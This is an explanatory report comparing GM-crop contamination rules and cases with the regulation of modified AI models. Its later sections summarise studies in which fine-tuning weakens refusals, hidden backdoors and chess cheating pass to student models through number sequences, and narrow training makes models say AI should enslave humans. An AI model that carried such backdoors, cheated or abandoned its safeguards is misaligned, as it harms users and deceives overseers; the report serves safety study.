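The formula assumes that the laboratory will detect a single GM seed. One seed ground up with 2,994 others makes up about 0.03% of the powder, which may be too little to detect reliably. The laboratory can instead test ten groups of about 300 seeds separately, so that one GM seed makes up about 0.3% of its group.

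A sample can contain a GM seed even when the lot is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.9% and an inspector rejects any lot in which a sample of 332 seeds contains even one GM seed. A lot at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing, but many lots well below the limit will also fail. The inspector could instead test 3,000 seeds and accept the lot if no more than 18 are GM. The table gives the chance that a lot passes under each plan.

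| True GM share of the lot | 332 seeds, none may be GM | 3,000 seeds, up to 18 may be GM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 72% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 37% | 99.8% |
| 0.5% | 19% | 82% |
| 0.9% | 5% | 4% |

Any sampling plan has to balance two errors: passing a bad lot and failing a good one. Both plans stop a lot at the limit about equally often, but the smaller sample wrongly fails 63% of lots that contain only 0.3% GM seed, while the larger one fails almost none of them. With the sample fixed at 332 seeds, the inspector can reduce one error only by increasing the other. For example, allowing one GM seed in the sample would fail fewer good lots, but it would raise the chance of passing a lot at 0.9% from 5% to 20%.

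The feed regulation's 10,000 grains are more than enough to detect 0.1%, but chance still affects the measurement. A sample of that size from a well-mixed cargo with exactly 0.1% GM grains will contain 10 GM grains on average, and usually between 4 and 16. The sample's true GM content can easily be anywhere from 0.04% to 0.16% before the laboratory begins its work. The uncertainty that the laboratory subtracts does not allow for this variation, because it covers only the steps from the treatment of the laboratory's own sample onwards.

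Because of the subtraction, a laboratory that only just meets the precision standard will pass a sample with 0.15% GM material about half the time. That may be acceptable for traces that regulators consider unlikely to do harm. For a dangerous capability in an AI model, a regulator would probably want to add the uncertainty to the result and accept more false alarms.

### Edits that a test may not identify

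All these tests need a DNA sequence that only the GM plant has, and some gene-edited plants have none. Editing tools can change a few letters of a plant's DNA at a chosen place without leaving foreign DNA behind. The same change could arise through natural mutation or conventional breeding, so a laboratory may be able to find it but not tell how it came about.

The EU's new law on such plants is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026), officially Regulation (EU) 2026/1388. It covers targeted mutagenesis, which alters DNA at chosen locations, and cisgenesis, which inserts DNA from the same species or one that breeders can cross with it. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

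The law treats category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones and exempts them from the GM rules. A plant made by targeted mutagenesis qualifies if it meets these conditions:

- Each substitution or insertion involves no more than 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. A deletion can be of any length.
- No protein-coding sequence contains more than three edits, not counting those in introns (stretches that do not code for protein) or regulatory sequences.
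- The plant has no more than 20 edits for each basic set of chromosomes, so species with more sets may have more edits in total.
- The edits are not intended to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

Cisgenic plants can also qualify. The inserted DNA may be longer than 20 nucleotides, but it must be a continuous sequence from the breeders' gene pool and generally must not interrupt one of the plant's own genes.

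Lawmakers meant these numbers to reflect the size and number of changes that occur in nature or through conventional breeding. The numbers don't depend on what laboratories can measure, but the Commission can revise them as knowledge of those changes improves.

All other plants covered by the law fall into category 2 and still need a risk assessment, authorisation, labelling and traceability. The developer must normally supply a method that identifies and measures the plant, as for any other GM crop. If the developer can justify that this isn't feasible, adapted requirements apply, but it must still provide some analytical method. For food and feed, the EU's reference laboratory will check the justification and publish its assessment. The European Network of GMO Laboratories' *Minimum performance requirements for analytical methods of GMO testing* already have a supplement with recommendations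 for such plants, but the Commission's rules and the reference laboratory's new guidance are still to come.

Undetectability was only one reason for the change. Lawmakers also argued in the preamble that the old authorisation procedure could be disproportionate, given the existing evidence on safety, and that it discouraged useful innovation. They considered the risks of category 1 plants comparable to those of conventional ones. Herbicide-tolerant plants are excluded even if the edit is tiny and impossible to trace, which confirms that detection was not the only consideration.

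Authorities will control category 1 plants mainly through paperwork. Seed must carry the label "NGT-1" and an identification number, and a public database will list the approved plants. Food made from them needs no GM label. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* provides for inspections and document checks in both categories, but laboratory tests only in category 2.

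Organic farmers may not use category 1 plants, but adventitious or technically unavoidable traces of them don't break the organic rules. The law sets no percentage for these traces, and one would be hard to enforce without a suitable test. Lawmakers wanted to spare organic producers any precautions beyond those they already take against conventional material. A tolerance for AI models could also work without a measured threshold, by relying on records and reasonable care. But the EU took this approach only for plants it already considered as safe as conventional ones.

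Critics dispute that the plants are undetectable. Ohne Gentechnik's *Detection methods* reports on a 2026 talk by Marie-Alice Fraiture, a molecular biologist at Sciensano, Belgium's public health institute. Fraiture agreed that finding the edit is not enough, since it could have arisen in another way. The method she presented combines the edit with detailed sequence data on the rest of the plant's genome to give a "genetic fingerprint" of one line. Some of that data has to come from the developer. The association behind the Ohne Gentechnik label takes part in the research project, called DARWIN, and wants the law to make developers provide the data.

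Fraiture's method recognises a known line by the DNA around the edit, so it is consistent with the EU laboratories' position that no test can distinguish identical DNA sequences by how they arose. It would probably work best on seed or whole grain from that line, and less well after breeders have crossed the plant with other varieties and changed the surrounding DNA. Developers will have to give the authorities relevant DNA sequence information to obtain category 1 status. However, they can ask for it to remain confidential if disclosure could significantly harm their interests, so laboratories that want to build such tests may not see it.

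## What happened when unapproved GM material got into the supply?

Between 2000 and 2008, unapproved GM material got into the US food or feed supply, or into crops meant for it, on six known occasions. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops*, a review by the US Congress's audit office, found no known harm to human or animal health from any of them. But some were very expensive, and the largest settlement was over rice in which only about six grains in every 10,000 were GM.

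### StarLink maize

StarLink maize produced Cry9C, an insecticidal protein that breaks down slowly in simulated digestive fluid and withstands heat. Both traits are warning signs for a food allergen. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink Corn* (2008), the agency was unsure whether Cry9C was an allergen, so in 1998 it approved StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food. It made the developer, which later became part of Aventis, responsible for keeping the grain separate.

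In September 2000 an outside laboratory found StarLink DNA in taco shells, and food companies later recalled more than 300 products. Farmers had planted StarLink on only 0.43% of the country's maize land that year, but pollen had blown into neighbouring fields, and grain had mixed during harvest, transport and storage. According to GMWatch's *StarLink tainted corn from 1999, 2000 crops* (2001), which reproduces a news agency's summary, Aventis estimated that small amounts had tainted more than 430 million bushels, though StarLink growers had harvested only about 80 million bushels in 2000. The StarLink protein also turned up in a hybrid that another company had produced in 1998 and never sold as StarLink. Natural Products Insider's *Cry9C Protein Found in Non-StarLink Corn* (2000) reported that Aventis could not explain how it got there.

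Aventis stopped selling the seed within weeks and paid for a buyback of the grain. More than 400 mills and grain handlers tested their maize with a strip that could detect about one StarLink kernel in 800. About 9.5% of the tests were positive in spring and summer 2001. By 2006, after more than 4 million tests, the figure was 0.01%. The industry kept testing for ten years because of a crop that farmers had grown for three seasons. EPA recommended in 2008 that the testing stop, and it ended in 2010, according to a bulletin from CTAHR, the University of Hawaii's agricultural college.

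Aventis had asked for a tolerance in October 2000, to last four years while the remaining grain passed through the food supply. It argued that people were eating too little Cry9C to be at risk. EPA's scientific advisers partly agreed. They saw a "medium" likelihood that Cry9C was an allergen, but a low probability that the amounts in food would cause allergies. However, nobody had reliable data on how little of a food protein can set off a reaction in a highly sensitive person, so the advisers could not name a safe level. EPA concluded in July 2001 that the evidence did not support a tolerance.

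Of these cases, StarLink came closest to involving a dangerous trait, and it is the one in which regulators considered a threshold and rejected it. Low exposure did not justify a threshold because regulators did not know how much was harmful. A regulator of AI models would have the same problem with a trace of a dangerous capability if nobody knew how much of it a malicious user needs.

Whether StarLink made anyone ill remains uncertain. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention investigated people who had reported reactions but could not confirm that any of the illnesses was a food allergy.

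Estimates of the cost vary widely. One study cited by GAO estimated that producers lost $26 million to $288 million in revenue in the first marketing year. Another found that the price of maize fell by 6.8% for a year, which would be roughly $1 billion on annual sales of $15.2 billion. Good harvests and foreign competition also affected prices and exports, so neither study could isolate StarLink's effect with much confidence. Farmers received $110 million in a class-action settlement.

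### A vaccine protein among the soybeans

In 2002 USDA inspectors found a few stray maize plants in a field of soybeans. The company Prodigene had designed the maize to produce a protein for a pig vaccine, and the plants had sprouted from seed left by an earlier field trial. USDA ordered Prodigene to remove them, but the soybeans were harvested first and went to a grain store that held 500,000 bushels.

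USDA discovered the mistake before any soybeans left storage and had them all destroyed, although the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) said that such a small amount of the maize would have posed no health risk. Prodigene reimbursed USDA for the destruction, paid a $250,000 fine, put $1 million into a trust fund for future clean-ups and agreed to outside audits. In 2004 inspectors found signs of another release. The company eventually agreed never to apply for another field trial.

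This was the only one of the six leaks that government inspectors discovered. Outside testing revealed four, and a developer's own testing revealed the other.

### Two cases of mistaken seed

Syngenta had developed two similar insect-resistant maize events, Bt10 and Bt11, and registered only Bt11. Some seed containers were mislabeled, so its breeders used Bt10 in lines that the company sold as Bt11. Farmers may have planted Bt10 on as many as 37,000 acres between 2001 and 2004, about 0.1% of US maize land. The two events produce an identical protein, so a protein test like the StarLink strip could not have distinguished them.

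Syngenta reported the error in 2004 and destroyed the affected plants and seed. EPA fined it $1.5 million for selling an unregistered pesticide, even though the agency had already found the same protein safe in Bt11. The fine would have exceeded $6 million if Syngenta had not disclosed the error and cooperated. USDA fined it another $375,000. The EU imposed emergency inspections on US maize until March 2007, and South Korea required a certificate that each shipment was free of Bt10. A trade group nonetheless told GAO that exporters had lost no significant market share, because Syngenta paid to test the maize and to divert any that came from contaminated lots.

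In 2008 the US government announced that Dow AgroSciences had found low levels of an unapproved event, Event 32, in three lines of its commercial maize seed. Farmers had planted about 72,000 acres with this seed, nearly twice the area affected by Bt10. Event 32 closely resembled Dow's Event 22, which US agencies had cleared and several importing countries, including Japan, had accepted. USDA explained the similarity to trading partners, and GAO found no detectable economic effect.

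### LibertyLink rice

LLRICE 601 was a rice that tolerated Bayer's Liberty herbicide. Aventis, whose crop business Bayer later bought, began field trials in 1998, which ended in 2001 without an application to sell the rice. In *Genetically Engineered Rice*, Endres and Gardner (2006) reconstruct how it was later found in the supply. In January 2006 Riceland, a large farmers' cooperative, learned that its rice contained traces of GM material, which it assumed came from maize or soya carried in the same transport. A laboratory couldn't identify the source because the amount was so small. Riceland collected more samples in May, many of which tested positive for the Bayer trait, and Bayer then identified the material as LLRICE 601.

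The company told USDA on July 31. USDA reviewed the rice's safety and approved a test for it before announcing the discovery on August 18. The level was "on the order of just six genetically engineered grains in every 10,000", according to the news report *Gene-Altered Profit-Killer*.

Japan banned American long-grain rice at once. The EU had a zero limit for unapproved GM food, and the European Commission's *Emergency measures regarding the non-authorised genetically modified organism 'LL RICE 601'* (2006) required importers to provide an accredited laboratory's report showing that each consignment contained none, and to pay for the tests. Bayer had supplied two detection methods, which American and European laboratories validated. The measures remained in force until June 2010 and, according to GAO, effectively ended EU imports of US long-grain rice, which had accounted for up to 10% of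 US long-grain exports. The EU's later 0.1% rule for feed would not have helped, because it excludes food and any crop that nobody has submitted for EU approval.

Investigators could test for LLRICE 601 and establish where it was, but they never found out how it got there. *USDA Concludes Genetically Engineered Rice Investigation* reports that they tested 396 samples from 57 varieties and found it only in one called Cheniere. USDA (2006) had traced it to the 2003 foundation seed, the stock from which growers multiply seed for sale. Cheniere and LLRICE 601 had both grown at a Louisiana State University research station between 1999 and 2001. The breeder there had left at least 120 feet around the GM plots, while USDA recommended only ten and Bayer's contract required 30, according to CNN Money's *Attack of the mutant rice* (2007). Endres and Gardner thought pollen was unlikely to have spread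 it between fields, because rice pollinates itself. They suggested leftover seed, birds, flooding or a mix-up during seed processing.

The search also found a related event, LLRICE 604, in a variety that another company, BASF, was selling. USDA stopped distribution of that variety, which may have cost BASF millions of dollars in sales.

Rice futures fell by nearly 14% after the announcement but had recovered by the end of September 2006. The loss of European customers lasted much longer, and about 11,000 farmers sued. Bayer lost every test trial, and in 2011 it agreed to pay up to $750 million while denying negligence, as DW's *GM rice settlement* (2011) reported. Much of the money was compensation for lower European demand. *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (Endres and Johnson, 2011) explains that farmers could claim this compensation just by documenting how many acres of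 rice they had planted, whether or not their own crop was contaminated. USDA took no enforcement action against Bayer because it found too little evidence.

### What made some leaks so expensive

| Case | Extent of the leak | Main cost | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarLink, 2000 | 0.43% of US maize land, then mixed into other grain | Over 300 products recalled; $110 million settlement | Withdrawn; testing until 2010 |
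| Prodigene, 2002 | A few plants in a soybean field | 500,000 bushels destroyed; $250,000 fine | Company barred from further trials |
| Bt10, 2004 | Up to 37,000 acres | $1.875 million in fines, plus testing | Seed destroyed |
| LLRICE 601, 2006 | About 0.06% of grains | Settlement of up to $750 million | Cleared in the US; EU tests until 2010 |
| Event 32, 2008 | Low levels in seed for 72,000 acres | No detectable effect on trade | Dow recalled unplanted seed |

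The damage from a trace of unapproved GM material seems to have depended largely on whether the importing country had already accepted something similar. The amount of material doesn't explain the differences between cases. LLRICE 601 and Event 32 were both close relatives of crops that the US had already cleared, and US agencies quickly declared both safe. But major buyers of American maize had accepted Event 32's relative, while neither Japan nor the EU had approved LLRICE 601's two relatives, which Bayer had kept off the market for that reason. Five cases can't prove that prior acceptance made the difference, and Syngenta's and Dow's cooperation probably also helped limit the damage.

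Having a test for the specific event also mattered. Riceland lost several months partly because no laboratory could identify the material. After StarLink, EPA had begun requiring developers of pesticide-producing crops to provide a quick detection method, but LLRICE 601 produced no pesticide and had never reached the approval stage. USDA relied on developers to supply tests and samples voluntarily. Endres and Gardner recommended that developers submit a test for every variety before any field trial.

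Almost all the documented harm was commercial. In four of the six leaks, regulators had already reviewed close relatives of the material. The absence of illness is therefore reassuring about those traits, but it is little evidence about whether tolerating a dangerous one would be safe. The two leaks with less familiar traits, StarLink and Prodigene, led to mass recalls and the destruction of an entire store of soybeans.

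### Reviewing safety before a trace appears

When LLRICE 601 reached Europe, the Commission asked EFSA whether it was safe. EFSA replied that the data were insufficient for a full assessment, but that traces in imported rice were "not likely to pose an imminent safety concern" (reprinted in Times Higher Education, 2006). Bayer had abandoned the rice five years earlier and never prepared an application to sell it. The main reform since then has been to collect safety data in advance.

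Under a principle the White House science office had set out in 2002, developers had to rigorously confine any experimental crop whose risk was unacceptable or unknown, and none of it could appear in commercial seed or food. If the risk was low, regulators might accept traces that met the applicable safety standards. Whether any trace was acceptable would thus depend on how much evidence there was about the crop.

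FDA put part of this into practice in June 2006, two months before the rice announcement. It invited developers to submit new proteins in food crops while the crops were still in field trials, so that it could evaluate whether a small amount would be a problem if it reached food by accident. FDA had completed seven of these evaluations by 2008. The scheme excluded pharmaceutical crops, and EPA was responsible for pesticide-producing ones. Participation was voluntary, and FDA relied on developers to come forward, although USDA had a record of every field trial and could have alerted FDA to new proteins. GAO recommended that the two agencies share this information and that FDA publish its evaluation results, which it had promised but not done.

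In 2008 Codex Alimentarius, the UN-backed body that sets international food standards, adopted guidance on low-level presence, meaning traces of a GM crop that at least one country has approved but the importing country has not. The guidance lets the importing country make a shorter safety assessment suited to small amounts. Countries that have approved a crop are expected to share their assessment, and details of where to obtain a detection method, through a public database. An importer that finds a trace can then start from their evidence. The guidance would not have covered LLRICE 601 in 2006, because no country had approved the rice.

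EFSA's *Guidance for the risk assessment of the presence at low level* (Naegeli, Birch and colleagues, 2017) is broader than the Codex version in that it covers GM crops that developers never intended for the EU market, even if no other country has assessed them. During the consultation, some member states argued that EFSA should follow Codex and require an earlier assessment elsewhere. Birch, Casacuberta and colleagues (2017) replied in *Outcome of the European Member States and Public consultations* that the Commission had already decided the scope.

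The developer must still apply for authorisation, which covers only unintended traces of up to 0.9% of an ingredient. It must describe the inserted DNA and its intended effects. It can normally omit the 90-day feeding study in rodents and the routine comparison of the whole plant with a conventional one, because any unintended changes in the plant would be heavily diluted. If there is a specific reason to expect a harmful change in composition, the developer must test for it. The developer must also consider single and repeated exposure, and EFSA looks at whether traces of several GM crops with similar traits could add up.

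The guidance excludes foods such as papayas and potatoes, which people may eat whole. If one papaya in a thousand is GM, the shipment is only 0.1% GM, but whoever eats that papaya gets a full dose. The reduced requirements make sense only where mixing keeps every portion below the limit. A similar problem could arise with AI models, because a dangerous derivative may be a tiny share of all derivatives but still give its user the whole capability.

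A more practical weakness is that a company with no plans to sell a crop in Europe has little commercial reason to seek approval there, unless it fears a bill like Bayer's.

### Does advance review make contamination normal?

Critics of the American response to LLRICE 601 thought that regulators were legalising an accident. USDA cleared the rice in November 2006, three months after announcing the leak, because it resembled a variety already approved. The Center for Food Safety's *USDA to Rubber Stamp Contamination of Food with Illegal Genetically Engineered Rice* accused the department of trying "to approve - rather than recall" an illegal contaminant. Other objectors said that Bayer had submitted much less safety data than usual, according to a summary of their comments by APHIS, the USDA agency responsible. Companies have less reason to prevent leaks if they expect regulators to clear whatever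 gets out.

This objection is strongest against clearance after a leak, when the government has exporters to protect and the food is already on sale. Regulators who review a crop before any leak face less pressure and can still refuse it. Such a review also does not have to replace approval or liability. EFSA's guidance leads to an application for authorisation, which the EU can reject. Under its 2007 policy, USDA may decide not to remove traces of a low-risk crop that resembles an approved one, but it can still penalise the company that let them escape. Bayer settled more than four years after USDA had cleared the rice, so the finding of safety did not protect the company from the farmers' claims.

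Public penalties were a weaker deterrent. USDA fined another company, Scotts, the legal maximum of $500,000 for repeated violations in its trials of GM grass, and Bayer paid the department nothing. Most of the pressure on Bayer came from farmers who could document a loss and identify the company responsible. Without such claimants, advance review could well have the effect its critics fear.

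## How do modified models lose safeguards or gain capabilities that nobody intended?

The GM leaks all began when foreign material entered the supply, but fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals without adding anything foreign. Models can also pick up habits, and sometimes skills, from seemingly unrelated training data, although it is much less clear how often this happens outside carefully arranged experiments.

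### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2023) first reported the finding in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They suggested two possible causes. The model might forget what it learned in safety training, or training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to be harmless.

Cao and colleagues tested this in November 2026. They fine-tuned eight chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five ordinary public datasets. Three of these (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca) pair varied instructions with helpful answers. The other two contain school maths problems and medical exam questions. Most runs were light, using LoRA and 1,600 examples, but for two of the models the researchers also retrained all the weights. They did every run three times, each with a different random seed, which fixes chance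 details such as the order of the examples. They then put 288 harmful requests to each of the 138 resulting versions, and a separate AI model judged the answers.

Harmful compliance rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 versions, and the type of training data largely determined which ones. It rose that much in 81 of the 90 versions trained on instructions, but in only three of the 48 trained on maths or medical questions. All three were versions of OLMo-2-13B trained on maths problems, and their compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. In five of the models, the two types of data had clearly separate effects:

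| Model | Harmful compliance as released | After light training on instructions | After light training on maths or medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34–59% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23–34% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46–92% | 22–28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13–22% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11–22% | 0.3–2.8% |

Retraining all the weights did more damage. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 54% to 84% of harmful requests, and Qwen3-8B with 41% to 71%.

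Ministral-8B shows why a limit on harmful compliance would be hard to set. As released, it complied with 24% of the harmful requests, more than any fine-tuned version of Qwen3-32B. A fixed limit of 23% would therefore fail the unmodified Ministral and pass every weakened Qwen3-32B. A limit on the increase over the base model would do the reverse, but it would require a reliable record of which base model the developer used.

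Chance also had a large effect. Runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended about 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart. After training on Alpaca, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34%, 47% or 59% of the harmful requests, depending on the seed. In four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset under LoRA, some seeds crossed the ten-point line and others didn't. A developer who tests one run therefore can't assume the next will behave the same way, even with the same data and settings. Crop-seed inspectors handle this kind of variation by testing each lot, and the equivalent here would be to test each set of weights a developer publishes.

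In the experiment, every version of the models also kept an internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests, even a version of Ministral that complied with 92% of the harmful ones. This counts against the idea that the models simply forget the difference. The distinction was less clear on requests from sources that the researchers hadn't used to build their probe. Still, repairing a model may not require teaching it the distinction again.

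Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it almost stopped doing so after training on instructions. Cao and colleagues left it out of their main results because they could no longer fairly compare its answers from before and after the training.

### Why some harmless data do more damage

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly. For comparison, they trained separate copies on harmful material and on safety examples, and recorded how the weights moved. The Dolly training moved the weights steadily in the harmful direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. The model's score on a safety scale slipped from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest, then fell below 1 even though the movement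 had slowed. The researchers' explanation is that a model tolerates small changes to its weights within a certain region and deteriorates quickly outside it.

Cao and colleagues saw a different pattern. In the light runs that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance had typically risen by 9 points after 200 examples and 18 points after 400, out of an eventual 22, so most of the damage came early. The two studies used different measures and different amounts of data, which may explain the disagreement, but the damage didn't grow in proportion to the training in either. A regulator therefore couldn't assume that half as much fine-tuning is half as risky, or work out a budget for successive modifications by simple addition, as the EU's scientific committee did for seed, pollen and shared machinery.

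The kind of training example matters as well as the number. Models refuse some harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Training a model to answer these requests teaches it to replace refusals with answers, and this habit can carry over to requests that really are harmful. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that this happens only if the model was strongly inclined to refuse the training examples and no superficial feature sets those examples apart. If there is such a feature, the model can learn a narrow exception and go on refusing everything else.

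They built a dataset that met both conditions, and a standard content filter flagged none of it. Three models trained on it gave clearly more harmful answers to harmful requests, though less harmful than after training on openly harmful material. The effect grew with the share of such examples in the training data, mostly once they dominated it. Adding ordinary examples weakened the effect but did not remove it.

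The researchers designed this dataset to cause damage, but a company could plausibly assemble something similar by accident. If its medical or security assistant kept refusing legitimate questions, the obvious remedy would be to collect those questions, write good answers and train the model on them. A filter for harmful content would not flag the data.

Ordinary Alpaca data, however, did little harm in this study. The average harmfulness of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to one set of requests rose from 1.01 to 1.13 on a scale from 1 to 5. When Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, its harmful compliance rose from under 1% to at least 34%. Wang, Hu and colleagues used a cleaned version of the dataset, fewer examples and a different measure. It's unclear which of these made the difference, but the name of a dataset on a model card is evidently a poor guide to what the training did.

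### What happens in models that people publish

Researchers designed all these fine-tunes themselves. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, instead examined models that other people had uploaded to Hugging Face. They started from four small base models with many derivatives and found about 2,700 derivatives, which a keyword filter reduced to about 1,300. An AI model then scored each derivative's documentation on whether it described the task, the training method, the data and safety. Han and Takahashi read the best-documented entries and picked a varied set. Their main comparison covers eight relatives of the chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four derivatives of Qwen3-1.7B.

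Each model was tested on 15 benchmarks, grouped into safety, help with cyberattacks, unnecessary refusals and general ability. On average, the Llama models scored 4.9 points out of 100 lower on safety than the original chat model. The Qwen models showed no average loss.

Two models account for most of the Llama figure. One is the base Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 17.5 points lower than the chat version. Meta made the chat version from this base model, so the base model can't have lost a safeguard through later fine-tuning. Excluding it reduces the average loss to 3.1 points. Also excluding Aegis-SFT-DPO, a derivative that lost 14.2 points, reduces the average to little more than one point.

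Some derivatives gained points on safety, including Vikhr-Instruct, a Llama derivative, which gained 6.2, and a Qwen derivative for calling software functions, which gained 18.5. The Qwen model also refused far more harmless requests than the original, so it had probably become more reluctant in general. Sushi-Coder, a coding model from the Qwen family, lost 13.5 points, which largely offset the other Qwen model's gain in the average.

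The sample is far too small to estimate how often public fine-tunes lose safeguards, and it isn't random. It favours well-documented models and deliberately includes some whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful data. The scores are also uncertain, since the three AI judges often disagreed. Still, the sample shows that derivatives of one base model can score much higher or lower than that model, so a regulator who tested a few of them would learn little about the others.

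Han and Takahashi also tried to repair the derivatives without retraining them. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through the original chat model and compared its average internal activity at the end of each kind of prompt. The difference gives a direction for each layer. They then made a patch, a small change to the weights that strengthens the part of a layer's output that lies along that direction. Finding the directions takes a minute or two on one graphics processor. The same patch fits every derivative of that base model, and a user can remove it.

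In the Llama models, the patch raised the average safety score by 8.5 points, to slightly above that of the original chat model. It lowered the score for answering harmless requests by 2.1 points and left general ability unchanged. The side effects were larger in bigger models:

| Models patched | Change in safety score | Change in score for answering harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight Llama models, 1 billion parameters | +8.5 | −2.1 |
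| Four Qwen models, 1.7 billion parameters | +3.5 | −1.9 |
| Four Llama models, 8 billion parameters | +1.3 | −4.4 |
| Four Qwen models, 27 billion parameters | +5.6 | −7.6 |

Three of the small Llama models were worse overall after patching. Han and Takahashi want to control the release of the patch files, because someone could adapt them to weaken refusals.

If regulators borrowed the EU's idea of "technically unavoidable" presence, a developer could hardly call a weakened safeguard unavoidable when a two-minute patch would have reliably restored it. This patch's results are too inconsistent to support that argument yet, especially in the larger models.

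### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can give a student model new traits. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues trained a student only on number sequences from a teacher model that favoured owls, and the share of the student's answers naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to more than 60%. They also trained a student on number sequences from a misaligned teacher. Although they had removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, the student still gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions. When they instead used the misaligned teacher's solutions to school maths problems, after filtering out wrong solutions and any sign of misalignment, the figure was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

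Part of the explanation is mathematical. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* contains a proof that applies when teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version runs as follows. Suppose one small training step on the teacher's own task moves its weights by *t*. The student, still at the starting point, then learns to imitate the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how the outputs on that input respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jt*. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

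*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jt*

where *η* is a small positive number. The overlap between the two movements is

*s* · *t* = *η* |*Jt*|²

which can't be negative, because it is a positive number times a square. The teacher had moved in the direction that improved its performance on its own task, so the student improves slightly on that task too, unless the overlap is exactly zero. The unrelated input could be anything, including numbers. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because the same change then has different effects.

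The proof covers one tiny training step, whereas real training takes many larger ones. In practice, transmission depends heavily on circumstances such as whether the teacher and student share a base model. Cloud and colleagues found almost no transmission between different base models, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same weights. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a weak effect across model families. A Qwen model prompted to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none.

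Traits pass more easily between different models if the student learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next word, not just from the words it produces. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), preferences for trees and colours passed between different small models in this way. Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can obtain these probabilities.

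Some traits don't pass from a teacher model to a student model, even when both are copies of the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compares this transmission with steering, in which researchers push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it answers. Steering could not induce a fondness for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and these preferences did not pass to students either.

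Whether a trait is transmitted also depends on the training method and the setting. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, transmission was strongest with adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. It also weakened when they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers under the system prompt it had trained with, but in only 13% without a system prompt. The paper's title is too broad for neural networks in general, since Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier. But the results give reason to doubt that a trait seen in the laboratory will appear in ordinary use.

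The most relevant evidence on dangerous capabilities is *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, October 2026), which tested whether a student model could acquire a skill it completely lacked. The researchers used 50,000 examples to train a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. The teacher then answered everyday instructions and continued lists of words. The researchers removed digits and any words connected with the task, then trained the student on this material. The student's predictions accounted for 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The student had thus learned part of the skill from text unrelated to it. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A student that learned from the text alone gave answers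 in the right format but had no predictive skill.

An existing skill passed more easily from teacher to student. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B counted letters in a list of words correctly 27% of the time. A student trained on ordinary text by a teacher that excelled at letter counting reached 44%, or 60% when a different set of weights was trained.

Dubiński and colleagues also transferred a backdoor from one model to another. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student model on number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at computer chess transferred this behavior through numbers. Its students tried to cheat in 58% of games, up from 11%.

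These experiments show that capabilities and backdoors can pass between models unnoticed, but not that this happens often. The teacher and student always came from the same base model, the students never matched their teachers, and the researchers adjusted several set-ups to strengthen the effect. A dangerous capability could spread by accident this way only if the teacher already had it. The need for a shared base model would be less of an obstacle, because many published models descend from a few popular ones.

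### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Training a model on a narrow task can also change how it behaves on other tasks. In a paper in *Nature*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes praised Nazi ideology or stated that AI should enslave humans when asked questions unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for GPT-4.1 fine-tuned the same way was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, and other teams have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and other flawed data.

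The same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in each training example explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up the intention implied by the answers.

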